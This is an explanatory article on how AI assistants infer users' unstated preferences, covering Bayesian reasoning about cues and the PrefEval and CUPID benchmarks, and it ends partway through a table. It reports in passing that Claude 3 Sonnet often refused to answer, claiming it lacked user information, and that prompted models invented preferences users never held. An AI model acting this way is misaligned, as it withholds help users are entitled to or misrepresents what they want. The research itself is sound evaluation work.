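# How AI assistants infer a user's standing preferences from implicit cues

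## Why users leave preferences unsaid, and what an assistant must work out

Many people regularly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with tasks like polishing an email, translating a text or planning a trip. Some of what a person wants changes with each request, but standing preferences, such as short answers, prices in euros or no seafood, hold for months. Users seldom state these preferences, so to follow them, an assistant has to infer them from remarks and habits that surface while the user is busy with something else. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models, the programs behind these assistants, do this.

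The message "dinner ideas for Friday?" leaves open whether the user wants recipes or restaurants, what they can spend, what they cannot eat, and whether they would like three suggestions or twenty. Some of these details, such as how many people are coming, concern only that evening, and an assistant can rarely infer them from past conversations. But if the user never eats fish, has no oven and hates long lists, all of that will still be true next Friday, and an assistant that has talked with them before may already have seen signs of it.

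### Why people leave things out

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative business in which speakers keep to certain maxims. One of them concerns quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, apply the idea to AI assistants. People pack as much intent as they can into as few words as they can, and they rely on the listener to fill the gaps from shared knowledge. (Formal models of such listening exist, and they matter most for deciding when to leave a preference alone.)

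People who live together can often leave their preferences unsaid. "Dinner ideas for Friday?" is a complete question when the listener knows whether the speaker eats fish and that the kitchen has no oven. An assistant being used for the first time has none of this information, so the same question is underspecified. After fifty conversations, it is less clear whether the user should have to supply it. The user may feel, with some justification, that the assistant has had every chance to learn, and repeating the information would then break Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to say no more than the listener needs.

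People also come to a chatbot to get a job done, and describing themselves is not part of the job. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, a dataset of invented users and their conversations, say that most users do not state their preferences to chatbots. They base this on a 2025 report from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which they read as showing that most users still treat language models as tools. This is only indirect evidence that users leave preferences unsaid, since someone could treat a chatbot as a tool and still open every request with a list of requirements. The inference is still plausible, because a person who wants an email polished has no reason to add that they avoid seafood.

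Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, have a settings field for standing instructions. It would capture much of what users leave unsaid if they filled it in thoroughly, but they would have to foresee which of their habits will matter. Users discover many of their preferences only when they get an answer they don't like. For example, a user may not know that they dislike bullet points until they have read several answers full of them.

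### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models that take more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and also understand people's intentions and values. The revision also removed most of the detailed rules on style. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) compared the new text with the August version in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* and reports that OpenAI intends users' preferences to take the place of those rules. An assistant therefore now has to infer many things that fixed rules used to specify.

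A new section of the Spec covers what a model may do with past conversations. The model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier ones, so that users need not repeat them, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it guessed. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists further rules:

- A request made in one particular setting does not become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
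- An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank.
- Where a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for instance, should check with the user when the payee's bank details have changed.

A strict reading of the rule about one-off requests would leave little room for inference, because users don't say which of their preferences are standing ones. But the assistant is also instructed to carry over earlier corrections, so the rule seems to require stronger evidence than a single request, not an explicit statement.

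OpenAI also limits what an inference can change. Context can override some defaults in the Model Spec if it makes the user's wish clear, but only an explicit instruction can override others, as 日本時事新聞 explains. A developer might want the stricter kind for political slant, for example. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

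In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both silently placing the order and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception. The reasoning, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases. The lava cake example is open to that complaint because the user had stated the earlier wish outright. It would be much harder to say what the model should do if it had only guessed, from a few remarks about dieting, that the user wanted to be stopped from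 ordering sweets.

Anthropic calls its counterpart for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz says it emphasizes character and virtue, while the Spec emphasizes principles and rules of action. If that is right, Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment when users don't say what they want.

Both documents set out aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so testing is needed to find out how well an assistant infers preferences.

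### Cues, and four steps from cue to answer

A user can reveal a standing preference explicitly or implicitly. An explicit cue is a direct statement of the preference, such as "I don't eat seafood". An implicit cue is behaviour or wording from which someone could infer the preference, although the user never states it. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help wording an email that happens to reveal their dining habits. The email might, for instance, ask a colleague to move the team lunch away from the fish restaurant, "or I'll be eating bread again". The assistant's task is to fix the grammar, but the email also suggests that the user doesn't eat seafood.

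That exchange is one session, a single conversation on one subject. A user's history is all the earlier sessions that the assistant can use. Histories grow long, so some products rely instead on a memory, which is a set of notes about the user that the assistant writes from past sessions and reads in later ones.

Between the email and a good answer to "dinner ideas for Friday?" lie four steps.

1. Notice the cue. While it corrects the grammar, the assistant has to register that the line about bread carries information about the user.
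2. Infer the preference. The line could mean that the user never eats seafood, or that they dislike that one restaurant. The email might even be somebody else's, pasted in for correction. Jiang and colleagues put such cases into their data on purpose, along with users who make up hypothetical requests to see what the model can do.
3. Judge whether the preference applies now. A dislike of fish bears on Friday's dinner. It has no bearing on a request to summarise an article about trawling, and it bears differently on dinner if the user is cooking for a friend who loves mussels.
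4. Act on it. The assistant can leave out the fish without comment, mention its assumption, or ask.

At the third step, an assistant can over-personalise by applying a preference the request does not call for, or under-personalise by ignoring one that is relevant. The fourth step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, as when a model has the right preference in its notes and still lists grilled salmon first.

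It is useful to distinguish the steps because the final answer doesn't show which one failed. If salmon is on the list, the assistant may have missed the cue, read it as a complaint about one restaurant, wrongly judged that the dislike did not matter on Friday, or written the list carelessly. Each fault needs a different fix. For example, more room for past conversation may help with a missed cue, but it won't help a model that applies everything it remembers.

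### How much a cue is worth

The second step, from cue to preference, has a standard mathematical form. Let *S* be the hypothesis that a user wants short answers, and *E* the evidence in the history. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

*P(S)* is the prior, the probability of *S* before the assistant has looked at this user's behaviour. A prior based on what similar people generally want is a population prior.

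An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. If three in ten users want short answers, the prior is 0.3. Suppose those users send a curt "tl;dr?" ("too long; didn't read") in half of their sessions, while other users send one in a tenth of theirs. The assistant then sees a single session containing one such message. Multiplying each group's share of users by its rate of sending the message gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for users who want short answers and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the rest. The probability that this user wants short answers is therefore 0.15 / 0.22, or about 68%. That is more than double the prior, but if the assistant assumed that every such user wanted short answers, it would still be wrong about one in three of them.

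Odds are easier to work with when there are several sessions. The prior odds that a user wants short answers are 3 to 7. Each session with a cue multiplies those odds by 5, because the cue is five times as likely from a user who wants short answers as from one who doesn't (0.5 against 0.1). Two such sessions multiply the odds by 25, which brings the probability to about 91%.

A session without a cue also changes the odds. Users who want short answers stay silent half the time and other users nine times in ten, so each silent session multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. If the same two cues turn up in six sessions instead of two, four silent sessions pull against them:

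$$\frac{3}{7} \times 5^2 \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 1.02$$

Odds of 1.02 to 1 are a probability of about 51%, close to a coin toss. This result makes sense because two messages is between the averages for the two kinds of user. Over six sessions, a user who wants short answers would send three such messages on average, and another user would send fewer than one.

An assistant's memory notes tend to record what happened, such as "user asked for a shorter version, twice". If they don't also count the sessions in which the user read a long answer without complaining, an assistant relying on them will estimate the probability at 91% when it should be 51%. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake by treating silence as evidence when the cue could not have occurred. If the four quiet sessions had been one-line translations, nobody would have sent "tl;dr?" in any of them,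 and the probability would stay at 91%.

Multiplying by 5 twice also assumes that the two cues are independent once the user's preference is fixed. Suppose both came on a day when the user was rushing between meetings. If the rush made the second message certain to follow the first, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 68%. If the assistant knows that the day was rushed, and everybody writes curtly on such days whatever they prefer in general, then neither cue helps distinguish the two kinds of user and the probability returns to the prior of 30%. An assistant may therefore learn less about a person from ten complaints in one bad afternoon than from two complaints a month apart.

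When cues are few, the prior strongly affects the conclusion. If only one user in twenty had wanted short answers, a single "tl;dr?" would have raised the probability to 21%. With a prior of 60%, it would have reached 88%. An assistant that takes its prior from a stereotype about the user's age or nationality can therefore reach a confident conclusion from very little behaviour, and it will be wrong most often about users who do not fit the stereotype.

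In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and language models do not run the formula when they answer, but it is still useful for measuring how far they fall short. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?* (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a small flight recommendation task in which the assistant had to infer a user's preferences as the interaction went on. The models did poorly compared with an optimal Bayesian model, and their performance stayed constant as they received more information. The lack of improvement is the more telling result. A poor start could come from a bad prior, which evidence would gradually correct, but a model that does no better after more evidence is hardly using it. Gemma 2 is far behind the models of 2026, so its scores are out of date.

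### How researchers build a test

Most experiments on this inference follow a common plan, which the seafood example can illustrate.

To build their test, Jiang and colleagues took short descriptions of people from an existing collection and had a language model expand each into a fuller fictional character, with an education, a job, relationships, beliefs and a way of talking. They then gave each character preferences, which might include avoiding seafood, and withheld these from the model being tested.

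Next, the testers have a language model write a session that contains the cue. For an implicit cue, they hide the preference inside another task, as with the email about the team lunch. Feng and colleagues worked in the opposite order, generating an everyday request first and then preferences that were or were not relevant to it. For the implicit version, they rewrote each plainly stated preference as several turns of dialogue. Sessions joined in this way form a synthetic history, which language models write around an invented user whose preferences the testers know.

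The testers can then add filler, which is unrelated conversation that dilutes the cues or moves them further from the end of the history. Jiang and colleagues lengthened their histories from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 (a token is a word or a piece of one) by adding sessions on debugging code and solving mathematical problems. The final user message is the test request, which the model can answer well only if it has inferred the preference. Here, that request could be "dinner ideas for Friday?".

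Scoring takes one of two forms. In the first, the model chooses among ready-made answers. Jiang and colleagues offer four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user, so blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The score is exact and takes little compute, but the options hint at the preference being tested, since a model that sees three fish dishes and a mushroom risotto may be prompted to think about fish. In the second form, the model writes its own answer, and another language model judges it against a written standard such as "reflects that the user avoids seafood". This is closer to ordinary use, where nobody lists the alternatives. But the judge makes mistakes too, and Jiang and colleagues use three judges for each answer to reduce their effect.

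A model can score well on a test of inferred preferences without reading the user's history if most people would choose the correct option anyway. Jiang and colleagues therefore removed questions that a model could answer correctly without the conversation, as well as those where an option marked wrong also suited the user. Only about 30% of the questions they generated passed all their filters.

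Testers use invented users chiefly because they need to know the right answer. With a real person's chat logs, a researcher who reads the line about bread is guessing just as the model is, and could settle the matter only by asking the person. An invented user avoids seafood because the testers decided so. (Whether invented users talk like real ones is a separate problem.)

Inventing user histories also lets testers change one thing at a time. They can state a preference plainly in one version and hint at it in another, keep everything else the same, and attribute the difference in scores to the form of the cue. They can also move the hint further from the test request, or give a character the preference a stereotype would predict and then its opposite. Real histories vary in all these ways at once.

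Privacy also makes real conversations with assistants hard to publish, since they can contain home addresses, diagnoses and passwords. Few people would agree to let any laboratory download theirs. Jiang and colleagues included made-up private details in their histories, such as phone numbers and programmers' access keys, because a responsible model should not use them to personalise an answer. They also included users who ask the chatbot to forget something it has learned about them.

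## PrefEval: a rejected option and a passing remark

PrefEval, a much-reused test, does include real conversations, but only as filler. Zhao, Hong and colleagues, from Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, released it in February 2025 and describe it in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025). The test pairs 1,000 invented preferences with 1,000 requests on twenty everyday topics, from restaurants to pets. It separates each preference from its request with turns from a public collection of a million chats between people and 25 language models. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The longest histories contain 300 turns, or about 100,000 tokens.

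Each preference comes in three forms, one explicit and two implicit, which makes 3,000 items. The request stays the same across the three.

### One preference in three forms

One of the invented users has a severe gluten intolerance and will later ask for must-try restaurants in Rome. The assistant can learn about the intolerance in any of these ways:

- **Explicit statement.** The user says in one sentence that they strictly avoid restaurants serving food with gluten.
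- **Choice among options.** The user asks where to have lunch near the office. The assistant suggests a salad bar with many gluten-free dishes, a panini shop, an Italian restaurant known for its pasta, and a pub with burgers and beer. The user picks the salad bar and says the other options "don't work for me".
- **Passing remark.** The user is a school librarian planning a reading event. The conversation, which in this form runs to between four and eight turns, is about scavenger hunts, children's novels and a trip to a bookshop. Along the way, the user mentions liking places with a café that sells "a gluten-free snack" because of a severe intolerance.

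The two implicit forms are hard for different reasons. The choice requires inference because the three rejected places all serve gluten but are also all heavier than a salad bar, so the user might be on a diet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't establish the preference with certainty. (In this item, the assistant's reply reveals the preference by calling the salad bar "a great gluten-free choice", a restatement that their own design rules out.) The librarian's remark names the intolerance, so it needs almost no inference. It is close to an explicit cue, but it comes up in a conversation about something else, and the difficulty is mostly in noticing it.

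Rewriting a preference can also change it. In PrefEval's seafood item, the user mentions an allergy in the explicit version, but in the choice version only calls a seafood platter "too seafood-heavy for my liking". An assistant that understood this perfectly would learn only of a dislike. When the user asks which Japanese dishes to try, it might reasonably put sushi at the bottom of the list, which would be a bad mistake if the user had an allergy.

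### Why a generic answer has to fail

A standard list of Roman restaurants is full of pasta and pizza, so it violates the gluten preference. Zhao and colleagues built every item around this kind of conflict. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write about 10,000 pairs of preferences and requests, then collected answers from five models that had not seen the preference. They favoured the pairs where those answers often violated it. After further filtering, they picked about fifty pairs per topic by hand.

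This makes lucky guesses rare. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the requests with no history, and it passed only 1.4% of them. But the rule also means that a 10% score on PrefEval doesn't show that a model ignores nine in ten of its users' preferences, because in ordinary use many generic answers happen to suit the user.

The rule also means that PrefEval doesn't penalize a model for applying every preference it has come across. Feng and colleagues classified the items by how much the preference should affect the answer, and found that it should dominate in all 3,000. PrefEval also treats its preferences as holding everywhere, whereas *Cupid* (2025) tests preferences that hold only in some contexts.

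### From yes/no checks to four errors

In the main version of the test, the model writes a free answer, and Claude 3 Sonnet judges it by answering four yes/no questions in separate passes. The answers combine into four types of error:

| Error | Breaks the preference? | Mentions a preference? | Is it the wrong one? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | yes | no | – | yes |
| Invented preference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
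| Inconsistent | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unhelpful | no | either | – | no |

If the assistant recommends a trattoria famous for its carbonara and doesn't mention gluten, it is unaware. If it recommends the same place "since you love traditional food", it has invented a preference. Recommending it "since you avoid gluten" is inconsistent. An answer passes if it contains none of the four errors.

An answer fails the helpfulness standard if the assistant asks for more information without suggesting anything, or if it apologises for not remembering the user's preferences before making suggestions, even good ones. An assistant that only asked "Is there anything you can't eat?" would score no better than one that recommended carbonara.

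Zhao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 answers for each form. The verdicts on whether an answer passed matched in 97% of cases for explicit statements, 92% for choices and 96% for passing remarks. That is good agreement, but the 8% disagreement on choices is about as large as some of the scores below, so differences of two or three points near the bottom of the scale mean little.

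### What the models of 2024 did

The main experiment used six models that are now long out of date, two each from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, Meta's Llama 3 family and Mistral. The researchers ran each model with and without a reminder, a sentence after the request in which the user asks the model to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer "consistent with my preference". The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models. Each score is the percentage of answers that passed, averaged over the twenty topics.

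| | Explicit statement | Choice | Passing remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request almost at once, no reminder | 62–80 | 26–41 | 19–40 |
| Request almost at once, reminder | 95–99 | 82–91 | 82–93 |
| After 10 turns of filler, no reminder | 10–17 | 6–8 | 6–11 |
| After 10 turns of filler, reminder | 46–99 | 50–91 | 21–93 |

Ten turns of filler is only about 3,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context windows of all six models. Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy falls below 10% at that distance for most models. The table shows slightly higher averages across all topics for explicit statements, but most of the implicit scores are below 10%. So are the scores of three stronger models that the researchers tested only on restaurant requests: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each followed 7% of explicit preferences after ten turns.

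On the same restaurant requests, the reminder raised OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, from 50% to 98%, and GPT-4o from 7% to 98%. The reminder doesn't say what the preference is, so these models must have been able to work it out from the conversation, but they often didn't use it without the reminder. Passing remarks show this most clearly. When the request came almost immediately after the remark, Claude 3 Sonnet took account of it in 19% of cases without the reminder and in 93% with it.

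The reminder helps with two of the four steps from cue to answer. It reveals that the history contains a preference, which makes the cue easier to notice, and it establishes that the preference applies to this request. The model still has to infer the preference and act on it, and at short distances most of these models could do both.

The models also had trouble finding the cue at long distances. After 300 turns, the reminder still raised o1-preview's score on restaurants from 14% to 98%, but it raised GPT-4o's only from 5% to 23%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed at 2%. At that length, with the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 55% across all topics on explicit statements, 55% on choices and 56% on passing remarks. If inference had been the main obstacle, it should have scored higher on explicit statements. A search program that showed the model the five exchanges most similar to the request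 raised the three scores to 70%, 66% and 66%, which also suggests that much of the problem was finding the cue.

### The price of a reminder

The reminder worked better than more elaborate prompts, such as asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer. But attaching it to every request would risk errors. Zhao and colleagues found that all their prompting methods led models to invent more preferences, and that Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, replying that it lacked information about the user. Both errors became more common as conversations grew longer.

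This is to be expected, since a model told to respect a preference it can't find has little choice but to make one up or say that it can't find one. Every PrefEval item contains a relevant preference, so the test can't show how often a reminder would do harm when there is no relevant preference, which is probably the case for most requests to an assistant. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which sorts cues on a finer scale of indirectness, tries a similar reminder on newer models.

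### Which implicit form is harder

Zhao and colleagues discuss the three forms mainly with the reminder in place. Without it, scores after ten turns are too low to distinguish the two implicit forms, but implicit cues clearly do worse than explicit ones when the request comes almost immediately.

With the reminder and ten turns of filler, nearly every model found implicit cues harder than explicit statements, but which kind of cue was harder varied by model. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3 Sonnet, followed 80% of preferences revealed by a choice and 61% of those revealed in a passing remark. Both Llama models also did better on choices. Both Mistral models did better on remarks, with the larger one scoring 85% on remarks and 76% on choices. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a difference between model families, with Claude and Llama in one group and Mistral in the other. Claude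 3 Sonnet fits that description poorly, since it did about equally well on both kinds of cue after 10 turns and again after 300, and did worse on remarks only after 70 (66% against 77%).

I'd expect such differences if the two forms test different steps, since a model that is good at noticing a passing remark may not be good at working out why somebody turned down a pub.

### Training, and the effect of more preferences

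Models that follow a preference when reminded might be trained to follow it without the reminder. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer requests with the reminder in place, then trained it on its own answers, using only explicit preferences from 16 of the 20 topics. On the other four topics, the trained model followed preferences better without a reminder than the original model did with any method they had tried, including the search program. Training with 10 turns of filler also helped the model follow preferences after 70 turns.

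The benefit carried over to implicit cues, but unevenly. These are the scores without a reminder, after five turns of filler:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, passing remark | 2% | 55% |
| Restaurants, choice | 4% | 14% |
| Hotels, passing remark | 15% | 74% |
| Hotels, choice | 11% | 52% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on explicit preferences also improves inference. The hotel scores support this interpretation, but on restaurants the model improved far more on remarks than on choices, and a remark like the librarian's hardly needs inference. Training may have done more to make the model look for preferences than to make it better at deducing them.

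The researchers also scattered statements of unrelated preferences through a conversation and then tested the first one. Surprisingly, models followed the first preference more often as the number of others grew. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B also did better at following a preference when the user had earlier said the opposite than when the conversation contained only the one preference.

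Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated talk of preferences draws the model's attention to them, much as a reminder does. If so, the standard version of PrefEval may be harder than real use in one respect, because it places a single preference among other people's conversations, while a real user's history would contain many of their preferences.

### Scores since then

The conference version of the paper adds three OpenAI models from 2025, again only for explicit preferences about restaurants. The best of them without a reminder, o3, followed 71% of the preferences after ten turns, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. After 300 turns, o3 followed 5%, and the reminder raised that only to 43%. There seem to be no published PrefEval scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether they still need the reminder.

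Work in 2026 has mostly used PrefEval to compare memory systems, running them on small or old models. Chen and Paracha, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, used ten turns of filler. GPT-4o mini followed 3.3% of preferences when given the whole history, barely more than the 1.4% it followed when given none. Six existing memory systems scored between 9% and 44%, and Chen and Paracha's own system, Leto, scored 60.5%.

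Leto writes a short profile of the user between conversations and includes it with every request, even when the profile looks unrelated. Chen and Paracha measured how often the preference reached the model, counting it as present if at least 40% of its main words did. With Leto, it was present 84% of the time, and the model followed it in 64% of those cases. The model therefore failed to follow about a third of the preferences it received, even with a short profile to read instead of a long history.

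Two other papers report explicit and implicit scores separately, both using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Han, Liu and colleagues' *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) uses four-option multiple-choice questions, each preceded by 50 turns of filler. With the full history, the model answered 32% of questions correctly for explicit preferences and 26% for implicit ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Their memory system, which learns both general and user-specific rules about what to keep, reached 89% and 69%. Every system they tested did worse on implicit preferences than on explicit ones.

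Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had the model write its answers. Their best system scored 78.5% on explicit preferences and 81.4% on implicit ones, and several others also did better on implicit preferences. MemAgent appears in both papers with the same underlying model, but Han and colleagues report 77% for explicit preferences and 64% for implicit ones, while Ke and colleagues report 45% and 81%. The answer formats differ, but that alone doesn't explain why MemAgent did better on explicit preferences in one paper and on implicit ones in the other. Until someone explains this reversal, the scores are safer for ranking systems within one paper than for judging how much harder implicit preferences still are.

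## CUPID: complaints about drafts, and preferences that depend on context

A gluten intolerance, like the one in PrefEval, applies wherever the user eats, but at work people often want opposite things depending on who the work is for. In the opening example of *Cupid*, a researcher uses an assistant to polish papers. The researcher wants to emphasize classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed about methods before, and computational methods when the co-author is Dr. Park, who favours them. Both are standing preferences because they will still hold for the next paper, but a note reading "prefers classical methods" would mislead the assistant when the co-author is Dr. Park.

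Tae Soo Kim and colleagues, led from KAIST in South Korea, released the CUPID test in August 2025. It contains 756 synthetic histories of eight sessions each. The cues are a user's complaints about drafts, and each preference applies only when a certain person, place, tool or activity is involved.

### What a complaint reveals

In one item, a mathematician asks for help revising a proof that Dr. Chen, here a senior adviser, will review. The proof, about scheduling a sports league, relies on simulations and on what a graph looks like, and so does the assistant's revision. The user then asks for a version without "computational simulations and geometric intuition". Later, in the test request, the user asks for an outline for the proof section of a paper that Dr. Chen will also review, but doesn't mention methods.

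In the complaint, the user says almost outright what is wrong with the draft, but not whether the objection applies to this proof, to all their proofs, or only to work that Dr. Chen will see. An assistant can settle that only by comparing sessions. The problem was different with PrefEval's rejected restaurants, where the user's reason was unclear.

Users also complain only when the assistant gets something wrong. If the first revision had happened to be formal enough, the mathematician would have had no reason to object, and the history would contain no cue.

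CUPID ties every preference to a context, so a model could do well on it by always assuming that context matters, just as it could do well on PrefEval by never assuming this. Real users have some preferences that hold everywhere and others that depend on the situation. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) includes both kinds in a set of 10,000 entries, each with a dialogue that implies one or the other.

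### Building the histories

Kim and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write most of the material. It first expanded short job descriptions into 252 characters, each with personality traits, values and a way of making decisions. It then listed eight "context factors" for each character, such as a colleague, a telescope or a weekly meeting, and gave every factor a backstory and a preference.

Two of the eight factors had to be similar but come with incompatible preferences. One character, a chemistry teacher, wants slides for regular classes to rely on visual demonstrations, and slides for advanced classes to rely on written explanations with small diagrams in the corners. The instructions also ruled out preferences that someone could guess from the factor's name, so a population prior should help little.

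Next, Claude planned thirteen sessions per character in chronological order, with the last supplying the test request. Claude tended to include the preference in the user's opening request, so the researchers had it write each request first with the preference and then without it, and used the second version.

Two other models then acted out the sessions. GPT-4o played the user and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, played the assistant. After each draft, the simulated user went through the same routine:

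1. It scored the draft from 1 to 10 against a checklist of what the preference requires.
2. It chose what to mention, which could include only one requirement that the draft failed to meet.
3. It wrote a short message that hinted at the problem, for example by pointing to a weak passage or asking a leading question.

The session ended when a draft scored 10. The user's closing message praised the draft in a way that hinted at any requirement not yet mentioned.

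The researchers chose a weak assistant because it would need more corrections and so draw out more cues. They also gave users the last word in the conversation, which they acknowledge real users don't usually have. Both choices make the preference easier to recover than it would often be in practice, where a better assistant would provoke fewer complaints and some users would fix the draft themselves.

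Human annotators checked that the user's messages expressed every requirement and that the test request didn't reveal the preference. The researchers then rewrote about 9% of the items. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a later test in which preferences show only in users' reactions, two annotators read 112 sessions and judged that a reader could identify the preference in 99.3% of them. Such cues can therefore be clear enough for people, so vagueness doesn't always explain why a model misses them.

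CUPID's histories are short. A session averages about 920 tokens and a whole history about 8,200, less than a tenth of PrefEval's longest. Even so, scores fell as histories got longer.

### Consistent, contrastive and changing histories

Twelve sessions come before the test request. By removing four of them in different ways, the researchers made three histories for each character:

- **Consistent.** Two of the eight remaining sessions involve the same context factor as the test request, and the user wanted the same thing in both. The other six concern other matters.
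- **Contrastive.** There are again two such sessions, but two others involve a similar factor for which the user wants the opposite, as with Dr. Chen and Dr. Park.
- **Changing.** Four sessions involve the same factor as the test request. In the first two, the user wanted the opposite of what they want now. One psychologist, for example, first wanted manuscript reviews to deal with methodological flaws before anything else, and later wanted them to emphasise theoretical contributions.

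Contrastive histories are a problem for any model that ignores context. Suppose that each session in which the researcher asks for classical methods multiplies the odds that they want them by 5, and each session in which they ask for computational methods divides the odds by 5. With two sessions of each kind, a model that pools them all multiplies the odds by

$$5^2 \times \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^2 = 1$$

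and has learned nothing. If it counts only the sessions about Dr. Chen, it multiplies the odds by 25.

### Scoring by checklist

In CUPID's inference task, the model reads the history and the test request, then states the user's likely preference in one sentence of at most 30 words. GPT-4o turns the inferred preference and the true preference into checklists of up to four items each. It then scores each item against the other preference, giving 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.

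Let *p* be the true preference and *p̂* the inferred one, with checklists *Q* and *Q̂*, and let *m* be the match score. Precision (*P*) measures how much of what the model inferred is correct, and recall (*R*) measures how much of the true preference it found:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{Q}|}\sum_{\hat{q} \in \hat{Q}} m(\hat{q}, p) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} m(q, \hat{p}) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

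F1 combines the two and is high only if both are.

For the outline that Dr. Chen will review, the true checklist has four items: every claim has a proof, the proofs are exhaustive and formal, they use classical methods, and they avoid geometric intuition and computer checks. Suppose a model infers that the user wants "formal proofs by classical methods, on one page". Two of its three items are right and the page limit is wrong, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. For recall, the judge might give half a point to each of the first two true items, a full point to classical methods and nothing to the last, which gives 2/4, or 50%. F1 is then 57%.

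To test GPT-4o as the judge, the researchers compared its matches with human annotators' on 230 pairs of preferences and checklists. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.77 between GPT-4o and the annotators' majority view, but only 0.47 among the annotators themselves. People evidently disagree about what counts as a partial match, so small differences in F1 mean little.

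In the generation task, the model answers the test request, and GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 10 on how well it satisfies the true preference.

### Where the models failed

The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, and the table shows six of them. "Relevant only" means the model saw just the sessions with the same context factor and preference as the test request.

| | F1, full history | F1, relevant only | Answer, full history | Answer, relevant only | Answer, preference given |
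|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 8.61 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 8.95 | 9.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 71.0 | 5.78 | 8.05 | 9.41 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 7.79 | 9.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 66.5 | 4.93 | 6.96 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 | 6.12 | 7.36 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1, close to that of the one-page example above. Its precision was 49.1%, so about half of what it attributed to the user was not part of the preference that applied to the request. Such mistakes matter because models tend to use whatever user preference they have. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) found in *PairPref* that eight newer models usually kept applying a known preference when the situation called for setting it aside.

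The last column shows that the models mainly struggled to work out what would suit the user, rather than to write a suitable answer. When the researchers told them the preference, seven of the ten scored above 9 on the same request with the same judge. Telling the models the preference removes the first three of the four steps from cue to answer and leaves only acting on it.

The middle columns separate two causes of the failure. The score for GPT-4o's answers rose from 6.46 to 7.79 when it saw only the relevant sessions, and to 9.20 when it was given the preference itself. About half of the gain came from not having to choose the relevant sessions, and the other half from not having to infer the preference from them. Determining which is the main limit in general requires considering all the tests together. Even with only the relevant sessions, no model reached 70% precision.

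Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this explanation poorly. It had the fourth-best F1 of the ten models but only the eighth-best answers, although it could write very good ones once it had the preference. It seems to have been able to name a preference when asked for one, but to have used it less when writing, even though the writing prompt also told it to consider the earlier sessions. The correlation between F1 and answer scores across the ten models was 0.76, which allows for such exceptions.

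### Wrong contexts and shallow guesses

To see how inference went wrong, Kim and colleagues read 100 poor responses (F1 below 20%), 50 from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and 50 from Llama 3.1 405B, which does not.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
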